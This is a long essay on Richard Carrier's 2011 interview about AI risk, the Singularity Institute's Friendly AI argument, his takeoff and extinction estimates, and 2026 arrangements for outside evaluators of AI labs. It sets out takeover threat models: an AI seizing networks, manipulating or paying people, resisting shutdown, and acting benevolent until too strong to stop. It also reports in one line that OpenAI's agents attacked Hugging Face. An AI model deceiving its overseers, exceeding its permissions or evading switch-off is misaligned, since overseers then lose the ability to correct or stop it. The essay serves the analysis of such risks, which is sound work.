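# Richard Carrier on Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute

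## Carrier, the Singularity Institute and the 2011 interview

Richard Carrier is an American historian and philosopher who has commented on artificial intelligence from outside the field. His fullest statement on the subject is a written interview published in 2011 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and the future of AI. In it he said he followed and supported the work of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 whose main aim was to make advanced AI safe for humanity. The Institute's researchers had come together because they thought a badly designed AI could plausibly end the human species. Carrier put the chance of that below 1 in 10^20, and it is not obvious how this estimate fits with his support for the Institute.

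Carrier holds a Ph.D. in ancient history from Columbia University. The author's note on his blog lists his specialities as the philosophy of naturalism (the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world), the origins of Christianity, and the intellectual history of Greece and Rome, including ancient science and technology. It also describes him as a defender of Bayesian reasoning, which assigns probabilities to claims and revises them as evidence comes in. When he introduced himself to readers of a new blog network, he singled out his book *Sense and Goodness without God*. None of this is AI research, though a Bayesian is probably more willing than most historians to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event.

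### The argument for Friendly AI

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained that anyone who wanted a clear version of the Institute's argument more or less had to construct it themselves. The complaint is partly fair, because the pieces of the argument are scattered over ten years of papers and web pages, but they do fit together.

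The argument starts with the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would therefore design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this self-improvement an intelligence explosion. It requires something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches humans across most mental tasks. Takeoff is the rise from that level to far superhuman intelligence, and a "hard" takeoff is a very fast one.

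The Institute leaned towards the view that an AI would improve itself quickly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) granted that an AI might run into diminishing returns after making the easy improvements. But they believed that what AI lacked was software rather than hardware. If so, by the time someone wrote the software, there might be more than enough computers to run many copies at high speed. They also saw no reason to treat human intelligence as a ceiling, because humans are only the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent that could. They feared that the AI's rapid improvement could be over before researchers and policymakers had safety measures ready.

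The next claim is that a superhuman machine would achieve its goals. The Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* borrows the AI researcher Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition alone nearly guarantees that a much more intelligent machine succeeds more often. The more substantive claim is about how it would succeed. The methods listed in the FAQ include breaking into computer networks, taking over their processing power, commandeering other machines to build more machines, and manipulating people, all faster than humans could respond. Carrier disagreed with the Institute mainly on this point, because he thought any AI would depend on power stations and servers that people can switch off.

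Yudkowsky and his co-authors dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and worried instead that such a machine would be indifferent to people. They argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and matter, which humans also need to live. The machine would also have reason to protect itself and keep its goals unchanged, whatever they were. The designers' good intentions would not be enough to prevent this. In one of the FAQ's examples, a machine told to maximise human happiness finds it easier to rewire people's brains, so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars, than to build a world they would enjoy. Testing would not reliably expose the problem either, because a machine with bad goals could do best by acting benevolent until it was too strong to stop.

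If all this is right, someone has to settle the machine's goals before it becomes powerful. The Institute did not think it would be enough to use safeguards, which limit what the machine can do rather than what it wants. MIRI gives several reasons for doubting that people could keep a superintelligence in a sealed box: its owners would be tempted to connect it because it would work better connected, it might talk them into doing so, and other laboratories would soon build more. The FAQ also argues against relying on filters that block harmful actions, because they set human engineers against something that outthinks them. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had already ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it might work well for a while but would then fail utterly.

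The Institute used the term Friendly AI both for what should replace safeguards and for the research on how to build it. Yudkowsky and colleagues defined it as AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while the machine improves itself. They wanted to guarantee the machine's aims rather than its results. Nobody could show by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Stability mattered because a self-improving machine might make a million successive changes to its own code, and none of them could be allowed to be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and colleagues were fairly hopeful that the machine's goals would stay stable. They reasoned that a machine that could foresee the effects of its own modifications would refuse to change its goals, just as Gandhi would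 refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

They considered the remaining problem, choosing the AI's goals, very hard. Human values are more complicated than they seem to us, and they change. An AI fixed to the moral opinions of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that a machine might learn values by studying people, or might do what people would have told it to do if they had known more and thought faster. They offered these sketches as topics for research.

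The 2010 paper also did not claim to know when an intelligence explosion would come, or to be confident of human-level AI within a few decades. It argued only that people should take the possibility seriously, given the stakes. Even that argument requires extinction to be a realistic possibility, which it would not be at a probability of 1 in 10^20. Goertzel condensed the argument into a chain from unproven design through hard takeoff to a mind that does not keep humans around. He said that it made sense if one accepted the premises, but that he did not accept them. Carrier also rejected a premise, yet he called himself a supporter.

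The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its leaders, who once hoped to build a friendly superintelligence first, now warn against building one at all. Malo Bourgon of MIRI questioned on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether it even makes sense to speak of controlling a superintelligence, and his colleague Nate Soares discussed the extinction risk in the podcast's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Soares and Yudkowsky also wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the podcast host Jim Rutt, they think a 2023 declaration that ranked AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war was a severe understatement. Carrier endorsed the earlier programme in 2011, which does not show that he supports the current one.

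### Kruel's questionnaire

The interview came about by email. Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, questioned a range of people about AI risk between 2011 and 2013. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, preserved the template of his letter. Kruel explained that he wanted to estimate how aware academics were of possible risks from AI, asked for the recipient's opinion "as a noted expert", and made clear that he was not a journalist and represented no publication. Carrier received seven questions, here in shortened form:

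1. By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence, if no global catastrophe interrupts progress?
2. How probable is human extinction as a result of badly done AI?
3. How probable is it that a human-level AGI modifies itself into a massively superhuman one within hours, within days, or in under five years?
4. Should researchers work out how to make AI provably friendly before they try to build AGI, and how much more money does the problem need?
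5. Do the risks from AI outweigh other existential risks (risks of human extinction), such as those from advanced nanotechnology?
6. How does present awareness of AI risk compare with the ideal level?
7. Is there a milestone after which human-level AI should follow within five years?

Kruel's question about extinction defined a "badly done" AGI as one that can modify itself and is not provably non-dangerous. This definition is very broad. In 2011 nobody had a safety proof for any such machine, or a clear idea of what a proof would look like, so even an AGI that behaved well for a thousand years would count as badly done if its makers had not proved it safe. Carrier replied that the answer depended on what "badly done" meant. Instead of using Kruel's definition, he supplied two meanings of his own, both based on how much more power the machine had than its makers intended. His extinction figures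 are therefore estimates for a partly different question.

Carrier's figures are also hard to compare with those of people Kruel approached later. A later version of the questionnaire included a question about extinction within 100 years, whereas Carrier's version set no deadline. It also replaced "human-level" with the more precise standard of being roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

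One version of LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, a wiki page about the project, called the questionnaire "unreflective" and "poorly thought-out". Kruel replied on the LessWrong discussion page that he had twice asked the community to help refine the questions, that he had changed them both times, and that they were neutral and to the point. But the fourth question conflated "provably friendly" with "non-dangerous". Carrier noticed this and wrote that a friendly AGI could still pose risks, as the Institute itself had been pointing out.

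Most of the people who answered Kruel worked on AI. Gyrodiot's list includes Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind, as well as Jürgen Schmidhuber, Michael Littman and Stan Franklin. Carrier, a historian of antiquity, was further from the field than two other outsiders Kruel interviewed, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose subjects border on machine learning or computation. Asked how an internet connection would affect the speed of self-improvement, Carrier said that he could not calculate how fast such a machine could learn and that the question called for a computer scientist. His answers are best read as those of an informed outsider with a trained interest in probability, and they carry little weight as technical forecasts.

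### Carrier's support and the rest of the record

Before his first answer in the interview, Carrier wrote that he followed and supported the Institute's work "on precisely this issue" and believed that all AI developers should. He gave the example of CALO, the research project from which Apple's assistant Siri grew. He added that his answers would therefore not be too surprising. Evidently he saw no conflict between supporting the Institute and the numbers he then gave.

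Some of the warmth in Carrier's declaration may have been politeness towards a host, because he seems to have mistakenly thought that Kruel, as a correspondent for LessWrong, was writing for the Institute. Later evidence makes mere politeness less likely. Some time after the change of name in 2013, Carrier used his own blog to recommend an article on the singularity (a loose term for the intelligence explosion and what follows from it) by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. This time he was not answering a questionnaire. He called Muehlhauser "brilliant and balanced" and told readers that if they read only one thing on the subject, it should be this article. But the article was a survey written to help sceptics make up their own minds, and one can admire it without accepting MIRI's conclusions.

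The interview is the best source for Carrier's views because Kruel printed Carrier's own written answers alongside the questions. Its weakness is that Kruel published no follow-up questions, so Carrier never had to defend a figure like 1 in 10^20 to him.

An earlier statement is available second-hand. In June 2009 Carrier published a blog essay, "Are We Doomed?", and when someone asked him about the singularity, he replied in a comment. The LessWrong thread *Richard Carrier on the Singularity* quotes several paragraphs of that reply. He called singularity talk "often muddled nonsense", though he also expected machines to outthink humans within fifty to a hundred years. There is little reason to doubt the quotation, which is long and continuous, especially as Carrier referred Kruel to the same essay in 2011 for his views on singularity claims. But it was a quick reply to a reader, and one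 participant in the thread urged the others to go easy on it for that reason, describing it as the product of shallow research rather than an expert's essay. Most of them ignored the advice.

Carrier later gave a video interview to Adam Ford, but the source used here is a written summary of it. The summary is fairly reliable on which subjects came up and Carrier's general position, but it is poor evidence of his exact wording or how confident he was. Where it differs from his written answers from 2011, those answers should take precedence.

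In what is evidently his own comment under the Muehlhauser post, Carrier directs readers to his post "Ten Years to the Robot Apocalypse" and remarks that the title is a joke but the content is not. He has also written on moral philosophy. In *The Objective Value Cascade*, he works out what a sentient computer would come to value if its makers gave it a single starting value, and he has announced a peer-reviewed paper defending the view that moral facts hold for all rational agents. Both are first-hand sources, but neither was written to assess the Institute, so using them to fill gaps in the interview requires inference.

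## Carrier's estimates of takeoff and extinction

Though scornful, Carrier's 2009 blog comment accepted the central prediction of singularity talk. He expected that within fifty to a hundred years, machines would outthink humans and design better versions of themselves than people ever could. This is close to Good's premise for an intelligence explosion. Unlike singularity enthusiasts, Carrier thought nothing very remarkable would follow.

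Carrier thought complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, implied that at some point it would be impossible to think "any faster or sounder or more creatively". He also doubted that extra intelligence achieves much, writing that people ten times smarter than himself make no more discoveries than others do, and by some accounts make fewer. He expected AI only to continue existing trends, such as the steady doubling of computing power known as Moore's law, until they reached physical limits. Cost might end them sooner, just as it has kept engineers from building a computer the size of the moon, even though they can already make computers more powerful by making them bigger.

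Participants in *Richard Carrier on the Singularity*, the thread that preserved the comment, had good answers to some of this. They argued that a limit on intelligence may lie far above the human level, so its existence proves very little. They also argued that nobody builds moon-sized computers because shrinking the components has been a cheaper way to get the same power, which will change once components stop shrinking. The point about clever people held up better. One participant suggested that a genius still has to work through a society of less intelligent people, and compared this to taking electric tools to the Stone Age with nowhere to charge them.

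Even so, Carrier was generalising from the narrow range of human ability, and from minds that cannot copy themselves or rebuild their own brains. In *New report*, a post announcing his paper on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". These are the gains a mind makes by putting more or faster computing power into its own thinking, and comparing one scientist with another does not measure them.

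### Human-level AI and the speed of takeoff

Two years later Carrier told Kruel that the chance of human-level AI was 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080, if no wars or disasters interrupted progress. These estimates were typical for the time. Twenty of the 37 experts Kruel interviewed gave a full set of dates, and AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* lists the medians as 2025, 2035 and 2070. Shane Legg expected human-level AI sooner, giving a 50% chance by 2028 in his own 2011 interview, according to TIME.

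In his 2009 comment, Carrier had called it unrealistic to expect machines to outthink people in less than fifty years, or before about 2059, but he later gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Both estimates could be right if machines need a couple of decades to go from matching people to outthinking them, but his takeoff figures make such a long delay unlikely. Kruel's condition that nothing go wrong in the meantime may explain part of the difference.

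Carrier did not expect a clear signal that human-level AI was close. He thought the nearest thing to a five-year warning would be a robot cat that behaved exactly like a real one, or a version of Watson (IBM's quiz-playing computer) that could learn for itself. But he estimated that once AI was as capable as a well-trained dog, the chance of human-level AI was only 10% within five years, 25% within ten, 50% within twenty and 90% within forty. Those estimates suggest that animal-level AI would come about twenty years before human-level AI, rather than five. He thought an unexpected breakthrough that put almost unlimited processing power on a desktop would raise the five-year chance above 33%, but he considered such surprises very improbable.

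Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had debated at length online in late 2008 how fast a machine would improve after reaching human level. Carrier said the speed would depend on when the machine arrives.

| When human-level AGI first runs | Carrier's chance that it becomes massively superhuman |
|---|---|
| At once (in 2011), with someone funding the project | Near zero within hours or days; 33% or more within 5 years; 67% or more within 10; 90% or more within 25 |
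| In fifty years, if one room with cheap automation and an ordinary power supply is enough for the whole job | 90% or more within days |
| Around 2500, with far more advanced technology | 90% or more within hours |

Carrier bases the estimate in the first row on the argument that a machine can become smarter only if someone redesigns it. In 2011 that meant manufacturing new circuits, extending a mainframe, supplying it with electricity and debugging the result, which takes months and a lot of outside funding. Thinking faster would help with only part of this work.

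Kruel had asked about a machine that thinks at human speed and has a 100-gigabit internet connection. Carrier suspected him of confusing intelligence with knowledge. He replied that a connection lets a machine learn more, and that a machine that does ten seconds of thinking in one second could learn ten times as fast as a person if the data arrived fast enough. But once it had learned everything a human design team knows, he said, it would be no smarter than the team. To go beyond the team, it would have to design something new and test it, which takes time and equipment.

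This account is sensible for hardware but much weaker for software, which a machine can rewrite and test without waiting for a factory. Carrier did mention software redesign, but the obstacles he listed were nearly all physical. A commenter on the interview objected that the hardware for human-level AI might already exist, with only the right program missing. The Institute held the same view. If it was right, Carrier's near-zero estimates for a takeoff within hours or days were too confident even for 2011.

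Carrier also assumed that an AGI would have no more control over the internet than human operators have. Some of those operators are criminals who run large networks of hijacked computers, and an AGI that matched them would gain processing power as well as knowledge.

### Extinction by consent and extinction by force

Asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction, Carrier first discussed extinction caused by good AI. He expected people to find *Homo sapiens* obsolete and choose to turn themselves into what he called *Homo cyberneticus*. He put the chance of this at over 90% if any AGI was developed. He estimated a 10% chance that the species would end this way by 2500, 50% by 3000 and 90% by 4000. Quoted without this context, his figure of over 90% could be mistaken for the chance that badly done AI causes human extinction.

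Carrier's tiny estimates are for what he called involuntary extinction "without replacement", in which an AI kills everyone and goes on propagating itself. Since the AI would itself replace humanity in that case, he must have meant "replacement" by successors who began as human minds. He gave no estimate for an intermediate case, in which people become machines because competition or coercion leaves them little choice.

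Carrier distinguished two kinds of badly done AI when considering extinction by force. Type (a) has more power than its makers thought they gave it, and causes trouble. He considered this probably inevitable and expected people to die, as they did on the *Titanic* and on 11 September 2001. But he thought people would prevail, and quickly by historical standards, because a technology rarely surprises its users in the same way twice. Type (b) has so much more power than its makers intended that it can stop them from taking that power away.

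Carrier argued against type (b) on the grounds that an AI would depend on human infrastructure. It would need a power grid that people run, servers that people can attack with axes or bombs, and an internet that people can shut down by hand. To escape this dependence, it would have to acquire its own power stations, factories and worldwide population of robots, and Carrier thought any such attempt would be too slow and too obvious to succeed. He added that by the time AI had its own infrastructure, humans would probably already be turning into *Homo cyberneticus*, and there would be no real difference left between the two sides.

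He then gave three figures. The chance of forced extinction from a type (a) AI is below 10^-20. The chance that a type (b) AI ever comes about is also below 10^-20. If one did, the chance of extinction would be between 0.33 and 0.67. Carrier did not combine these, but it is easy to do. Since he regarded type (a) as close to certain, its probability can stand at 1:

P(forced extinction) < 1 × 10^-20 + 10^-20 × 0.67 ≈ 1.7 × 10^-20

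With 0.33 in place of 0.67, the total is about 1.3 × 10^-20. With either figure, the first term, for a machine that anybody can switch off, is larger than the term for a machine that nobody can switch off, because Carrier gave the same limit to two different things.

### Whether anyone can know this

A total of 1.7 × 10^-20 is about one chance in 60 billion billion. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of about 10^-5 per decade. At that rate, a species faces a risk of 1.7 × 10^-20 every half a microsecond or so. Carrier set no time limit on his type (a) figure, so he was in effect claiming that unruly AI is less likely to ever wipe out humanity than ordinary causes are to wipe out a typical mammal species in the next microsecond.

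Commenters on the interview called the figures wildly overconfident. One commenter partly defended them, arguing that Carrier had described type (a) as the kind of AI that people overcome, so the chance of humans losing to it is very small by definition. This defence has some merit because, although Carrier presented human victory as a prediction, his contrast with type (b) implies that people can still take away a type (a) machine's power.

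Even if people can switch a machine off, they might not do it in time, because the machine could do something irreversible before anyone noticed. The defence also doesn't apply to type (b). For that type, Carrier relies entirely on his claim that such a machine will almost certainly never exist, which is a claim about engineering and cannot be true by definition.

Carrier also supported the type (a) figure by arguing that an AI that does not attack at its first opportunity becomes rapidly less likely to attack later, so the total risk approaches a limit even over infinite time. The mathematics is sound. If the risk halves every year, for example, the total never exceeds twice the first year's risk. But this shows only that the total is finite. To keep it below 10^-20, the first year's risk must already be smaller than that, and Carrier gave no separate reason to think so. The assumed decline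 is also doubtful, because the Institute worried that a machine with bad goals would behave well until it was strong enough to win. People will also presumably keep building new machines, each with its own first opportunity to attack.

More fundamentally, an estimate cannot be more certain than the argument behind it. If Carrier was 99.9999% sure of his infrastructure argument, and there was only one chance in a thousand of extinction if it failed, the risk would be one in a billion, about 60 billion times his total. He was plainly less sure than that. One step of the argument says that humans will "probably" be changing into machines by the time AI can support itself, and a Bayesian estimate has to include that uncertainty.

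Carrier may not have meant the numbers literally, and most likely used 10^-20 to mean "never". Elsewhere in the interview he wrote that AI "just isn't" an existential risk and that the probability of such a risk tends to zero. He put the probability of AI as a collection of ordinary risks, which may kill thousands or millions of people but do not end the species, as tending to one. He called ordinary risks "billions upon billions" of times more likely than extinction. A billion times a billion is 10^18, which is not far from the ratio his figures imply.

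Carrier said that all existential risks were too improbable to rank, but he also ranked comets, asteroids, gamma-ray bursts and supervolcanoes far above any man-made cause. Commenters offered nuclear war as a counterexample. One argued that the Cold War alone implied a man-made extinction risk of over 10%, but another pointed out that this confuses the chance of a nuclear war with the chance that nobody survives it. The second commenter still expected nuclear weapons to pose a greater extinction risk over the next century than natural disasters. That seems right, if only because scientists can estimate how rarely large asteroids hit Earth, but nobody can do the same for wars.

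Opinion has since moved away from Carrier's ranking. Mandel (2023) examined forecasts and opinion data from experts and non-experts, and found that they saw a greater risk of catastrophe or extinction from AGI than from other existential threats. These data show how people perceive the risks, and those perceptions could be wrong.

Like Carrier, many of Kruel's experts thought extinction unlikely. In the sample of answers that AI Impacts published, Peter Gacs put the probability at "near 1%", Tim Finin at 0.001 and Pat Hayes at zero, and Hayes called the whole idea ludicrous. Pei Wang declined to give a probability because he did not think the concept made sense here. Carrier's answer was unusual mainly because he gave such a small, exact number.

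### A takeoff in days and a replacement in centuries

Carrier's 50% and 90% dates for human-level AI fall on either side of 2061, fifty years after the interview. By his own estimates, then, there was a fair chance that the first AGI would arrive around 2061 or later. If the single automated room existed by then, that AGI would probably become massively superhuman within days. Yet he gave *Homo sapiens* only a 10% chance of having been replaced by 2500, so unmodified people could be living alongside machines far more intelligent than they are for more than four centuries.

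This matters because he relied on the opposite order of events, saying that AI would become independent of human infrastructure so late that people would by then be merging with it. This could be true only if the merger is well under way long before the old species disappears, or if a superhuman machine needs centuries to acquire power stations and robots. The first is possible, since he dated only the end of the process. The second is hard to believe if a better mind can be designed, built and powered in one room in a week. Money and slow manufacturing held back takeoff in his 2011 scenario and also keep a machine dependent on people, but he expected both obstacles to shrink.

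Carrier could reply that intelligence is not the same as control of infrastructure. A machine may become a genius in a few days and still depend on electricity from outside. It could design a power station quickly, but building one takes concrete, permits and several years, during which people can see what is going on. This reply fits what he wrote in 2009 about brilliant people who achieve no more than others. It also removes the formal contradiction, because a takeoff in intelligence need not lead to a takeover. It is a good reason to think that a takeover would be slower and harder than the Institute feared.

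It does not justify an estimate anywhere near 10^-20. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues that AI systems could be catastrophically dangerous even if they could act only by manipulating or paying people. A machine that can hire people does not need its own robots, and its purchases of servers and electricity would look like ordinary business. An AI could also cause extinction without outlasting humanity. J. Storrs Hall, another of Kruel's experts, thought the most likely case was that a military would build an AI into a doomsday device and a rival would then provoke it, which would mean that humans had deliberately supplied the infrastructure.

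Carrier also described a distant future in which "god" AIs run simulations full of digitised humans and could delete them at will. He thought this likely, given enough time. Those humans could hardly switch off the AIs hosting them, so his own view implies that we should expect machines beyond human control. Such machines fall outside his definition of type (b) only if their makers meant them to have that much power. He argued that one rogue AI would not end humanity because many AIs would be running many simulations, but he gave no figure for the chance that all of them would go wrong.

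### The record to late 2026

People now disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, but the evidence it collects is still impressive. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests AI systems in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% when the testing software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

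Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, preferred the term "proto-AGI" because he saw no robust human-level ability across the whole range of real life. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the meaning of "AGI" has slipped since the term was confined to technical papers. Kruel's later questionnaire covered only scientific and technical work and allowed the machine's abilities to be uneven. By that standard, Huang and Brockman have the stronger argument.

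Carrier's estimates have held up fairly well. A straight line between his 10% in 2020 and his 50% in 2040 gives about a 22% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, compared with about 14% on the median dates of Kruel's respondents. His 50% date of 2040 now looks late, and Legg's 2028 looks much better, but an arrival around now is well within Carrier's range. He was wrong about how AGI would develop, because he expected the CALO project to produce increasingly sophisticated relatives of Siri. He thought Siri itself might have as much as a 1% chance of becoming an AGI within ten years, which it did not. He correctly predicted that AGI would come gradually and unexpectedly, and that people would debate "when or whether" it had.

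His forecast that people will always prevail over type (a) machines is much harder to check. Even if a thousand accidents of the kind he expected all ended without disaster, the usual statistical rule would only justify putting the chance of extinction per accident below about 0.3%, which is still about 300 million billion times Carrier's limit.

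## Whether research on Friendly AI was urgent and well aimed

Although Carrier put the risk of extinction near zero, he answered yes when Kruel asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they try to build AGI. The rest of his reply supports a weaker position. He said that "at the very least" developers should take the risks seriously and make them a concern in every project, but he put off the proof until after AGI exists.

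Carrier proposed that developers first limit an AGI's power when it appears, then explore how to make it friendly, then provably friendly, and only then provably safe. He expected AGI to help with this research, and he thought that once it existed, the need to invest heavily in safety would be "universally obvious". Taken literally, this means his answer to Kruel's question was no.

### Making a ship safe without having built one

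Carrier's reason was that before AGI exists, researchers have no working model to test. He compared them to people who want to make a ship safe but can do little because they have never built or tested a vessel, know of no other vessel, and do not know the laws of buoyancy.

History supports this comparison up to a point. People crossed seas for thousands of years before Archimedes explained why things float, so builders can make a craft fairly safe by trial and error, without a theory. But they learned partly from wrecks, which killed only the people on board. Carrier could recommend the same method for AI because he thought humanity would survive every accident. Anyone who thinks a single accident could kill everyone has no reason to accept that method, so the ship argument works against the Institute only if his estimate of the extinction risk is roughly right.

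He also understated how much people could do in advance. Yudkowsky and colleagues listed several kinds of research that did not require a working AGI. Computer scientists could study Gödel machines, theoretical programs that rewrite themselves only in ways they can prove to be improvements. Economists and game theorists could model how AI might grow. Political scientists could look for ways to avoid an arms race won by whoever was most willing to trade safety for speed, a problem that hardly depends on how AGI works.

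The same paper concedes part of Carrier's point. It predicts that learning how to reduce the risks will become easier as advanced AI gets closer, so it recommends starting with work whose benefits compound. So both sides expected to learn more later but disagreed about how much had to be ready by then.

### What Carrier would have paid for

Carrier advised assigning an expert on AI risk to every AGI design team, to monitor everything the team did and make sure safeguards were in place before each step. He worried that Apple might have nobody doing this for Siri, which he gave up to a 1% chance of becoming an AGI within ten years unless Apple was deliberately limiting its abilities. He thought one person with "real power to implement safeguards" would be enough, at no more than $250,000 a year including benefits and overheads, and that the safeguards themselves would cost very little.

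Kruel offered answers about funding that ranged from "less" to "vastly more". Carrier chose "a little more" for monitoring because he had the impression that developers were not taking the problem seriously, though he admitted that he didn't know what they were spending. He also said that awareness of AI risk was very low, "even among AI developers it seems". Carrier was an outsider, but Yudkowsky, who knew the field much better, had a similar impression. According to a transcript on Open Philanthropy's website, Yudkowsky said in a 2013 discussion of MIRI's strategy that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own.

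Carrier wanted to spend "much more" on studying moral thinking, but only because he expected the research to benefit people directly. It could show how to make ordinary people better and how to detect bad ones, which would justify the spending even if nobody ever built an AGI. The same research could also serve as work on moral thinking in minds without the structure of a human brain.

This is a sensible way to fund research whose main purpose may be decades away. But it means he justified the largest increase he recommended without relying on the danger from AI. The research would also address only half of the Institute's problem. Knowing more about human morality might help designers choose a machine's goals, but it would not show them how to keep those goals stable while the machine rewrites itself.

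### The case from ordinary risk

Carrier thought AI should get full attention because it was nearly certain to cause ordinary harm. He saw no need to rank it against other dangers, since he believed any definite risk deserves a proper response. A country keeps preparing for earthquakes even when terrorism is a serious threat.

A short calculation shows how completely ordinary risk carries his case. Suppose AI accidents are certain to kill a thousand people, which is at the low end of the "thousands or millions" he had in mind, and that extinction would kill the 7 billion people alive in 2011. His figures imply a total chance of forced extinction of at most about 1.7 × 10^-20, so the expected losses are:

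Ordinary accidents: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 deaths

Extinction: 1.7 × 10^-20 × 7 × 10^9 ≈ 1.2 × 10^-10 deaths

On Carrier's numbers, the expected loss from ordinary accidents, a thousand deaths, is about 8 trillion times larger than the expected loss from extinction. If a government were willing to pay $10 million to prevent one death, it should pay about a tenth of a cent to remove the extinction risk entirely. Including 10^16 future people raises the expected loss from extinction to only 0.00017 deaths. To match the thousand accidental deaths, extinction would have to mean the loss of about 6 × 10^22 lives, which assumes a future population spread over many worlds. The Institute argued that the size of the stakes justified acting under uncertainty, but on these numbers that argument fails unless the future population is that large.

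His Siri monitor, by contrast, looks like good value. If Siri had a 1% chance of becoming an AGI within ten years, and would then have killed a thousand people, the expected loss was ten deaths. Ten years of monitoring would have cost $2.5 million, or $250,000 per expected death if the monitor would have prevented them all.

A little doubt about Carrier's estimate is enough to revive the Institute's argument for anyone who cares about future generations. At an extinction risk of one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is ten million if the 10^16 future people count. Among people now alive it is seven, far fewer than ordinary accidents kill.

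Another reason Carrier did not worry about the difference between ordinary and existential risks was that he thought reducing the first also reduces the second. For example, he said that limits on who can build nuclear weapons prevent both small attacks and annihilation. This is less clear for AI, because safeguards that stop today's machines from causing accidents might fail against a machine that behaves well until it is too strong to stop.

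The argument from ordinary risk also supports monitors and safeguards much better than it supports the Institute's own research. The Institute mainly studied how to keep a machine's goals good while it improved itself beyond human control, and Carrier thought such a machine would almost certainly never exist. He could consistently back the Institute for drawing attention to the dangers of AI, but by his own estimates its central project was misdirected.

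### Whether waiting for AGI would be too late

The Institute objected to waiting mainly because the first AI able to do research as well as a person might become superintelligent before anyone had safety measures ready. By Carrier's estimates, an AGI built in 2011 would have needed years to improve itself, which partly answers the objection, but one first built around 2061 might need only days. That leaves the objection unanswered for the later machine, so his order of work is reckless there, though reasonable for the earlier one.

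Even in a slow takeoff, some AGI designs may be impossible to make friendly after they are built. In the 2013 transcript on Open Philanthropy's website, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing safety results to an AGI project that was about to destroy the world. He said its builders would need to have worked with that concern from the start. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees about its behaviour. He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other narrow methods, with no such guarantees.

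Two machine-learning researchers at the meeting were not convinced. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, doubted that using perception systems nobody fully understood necessarily made an AI dangerous. Jacob Steinhardt thought developers could add safety at a late stage if researchers had already done enough technical work on it. If he was right, Carrier's order would be feasible, but early research would also be more valuable, because developers who leave safety until late need more of that research done beforehand.

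Yudkowsky also questioned how much anyone could learn from tests. After a thousand safe draws from a barrel, he said, he would trust the next draw from the same barrel. But a superintelligence would operate in conditions no earlier test had covered, so a good record before then would prove little. This is a serious objection to Carrier's plan, which depends on learning from working models. The objection is weaker if capabilities grow in small steps, because then each machine is a fairly good guide to the next.

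Carrier expected AGI to arrive in small steps, with people debating whether it had arrived. This is a problem for his view, because developers cannot start limiting AGI as soon as it exists if they do not know when that happens. The need for safety spending also cannot become obvious to everyone once AGI exists if people are still arguing about whether it does.

Carrier's best reply is that nobody needs to identify the moment when a machine crosses the line. He wanted an expert on every AGI team, and a monitor for Siri while it was still a simple assistant, so that the limits would already be in place. Gradual progress would also let researchers practise on simpler systems before anyone built an advanced one. This reply supports setting limits first, provided that developers are willing to monitor their systems while the danger still looks small, but Carrier himself said they were not taking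 it seriously.

### Monitors on the payroll and evaluators from outside

Companies began to take the idea of a resident expert more seriously after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR and cannot veto what it publishes, though it can require cuts.

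Carrier's monitor would have been an employee, and so would fail the test in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. Independence matters because an employee who reports a serious problem risks losing their salary. But Carrier's monitor would have had the power to impose safeguards, which METR lacks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke, and that its staff are too close socially to the people they assess. The point about authority would also apply to Carrier's monitor, since a company can dismiss its own employees.

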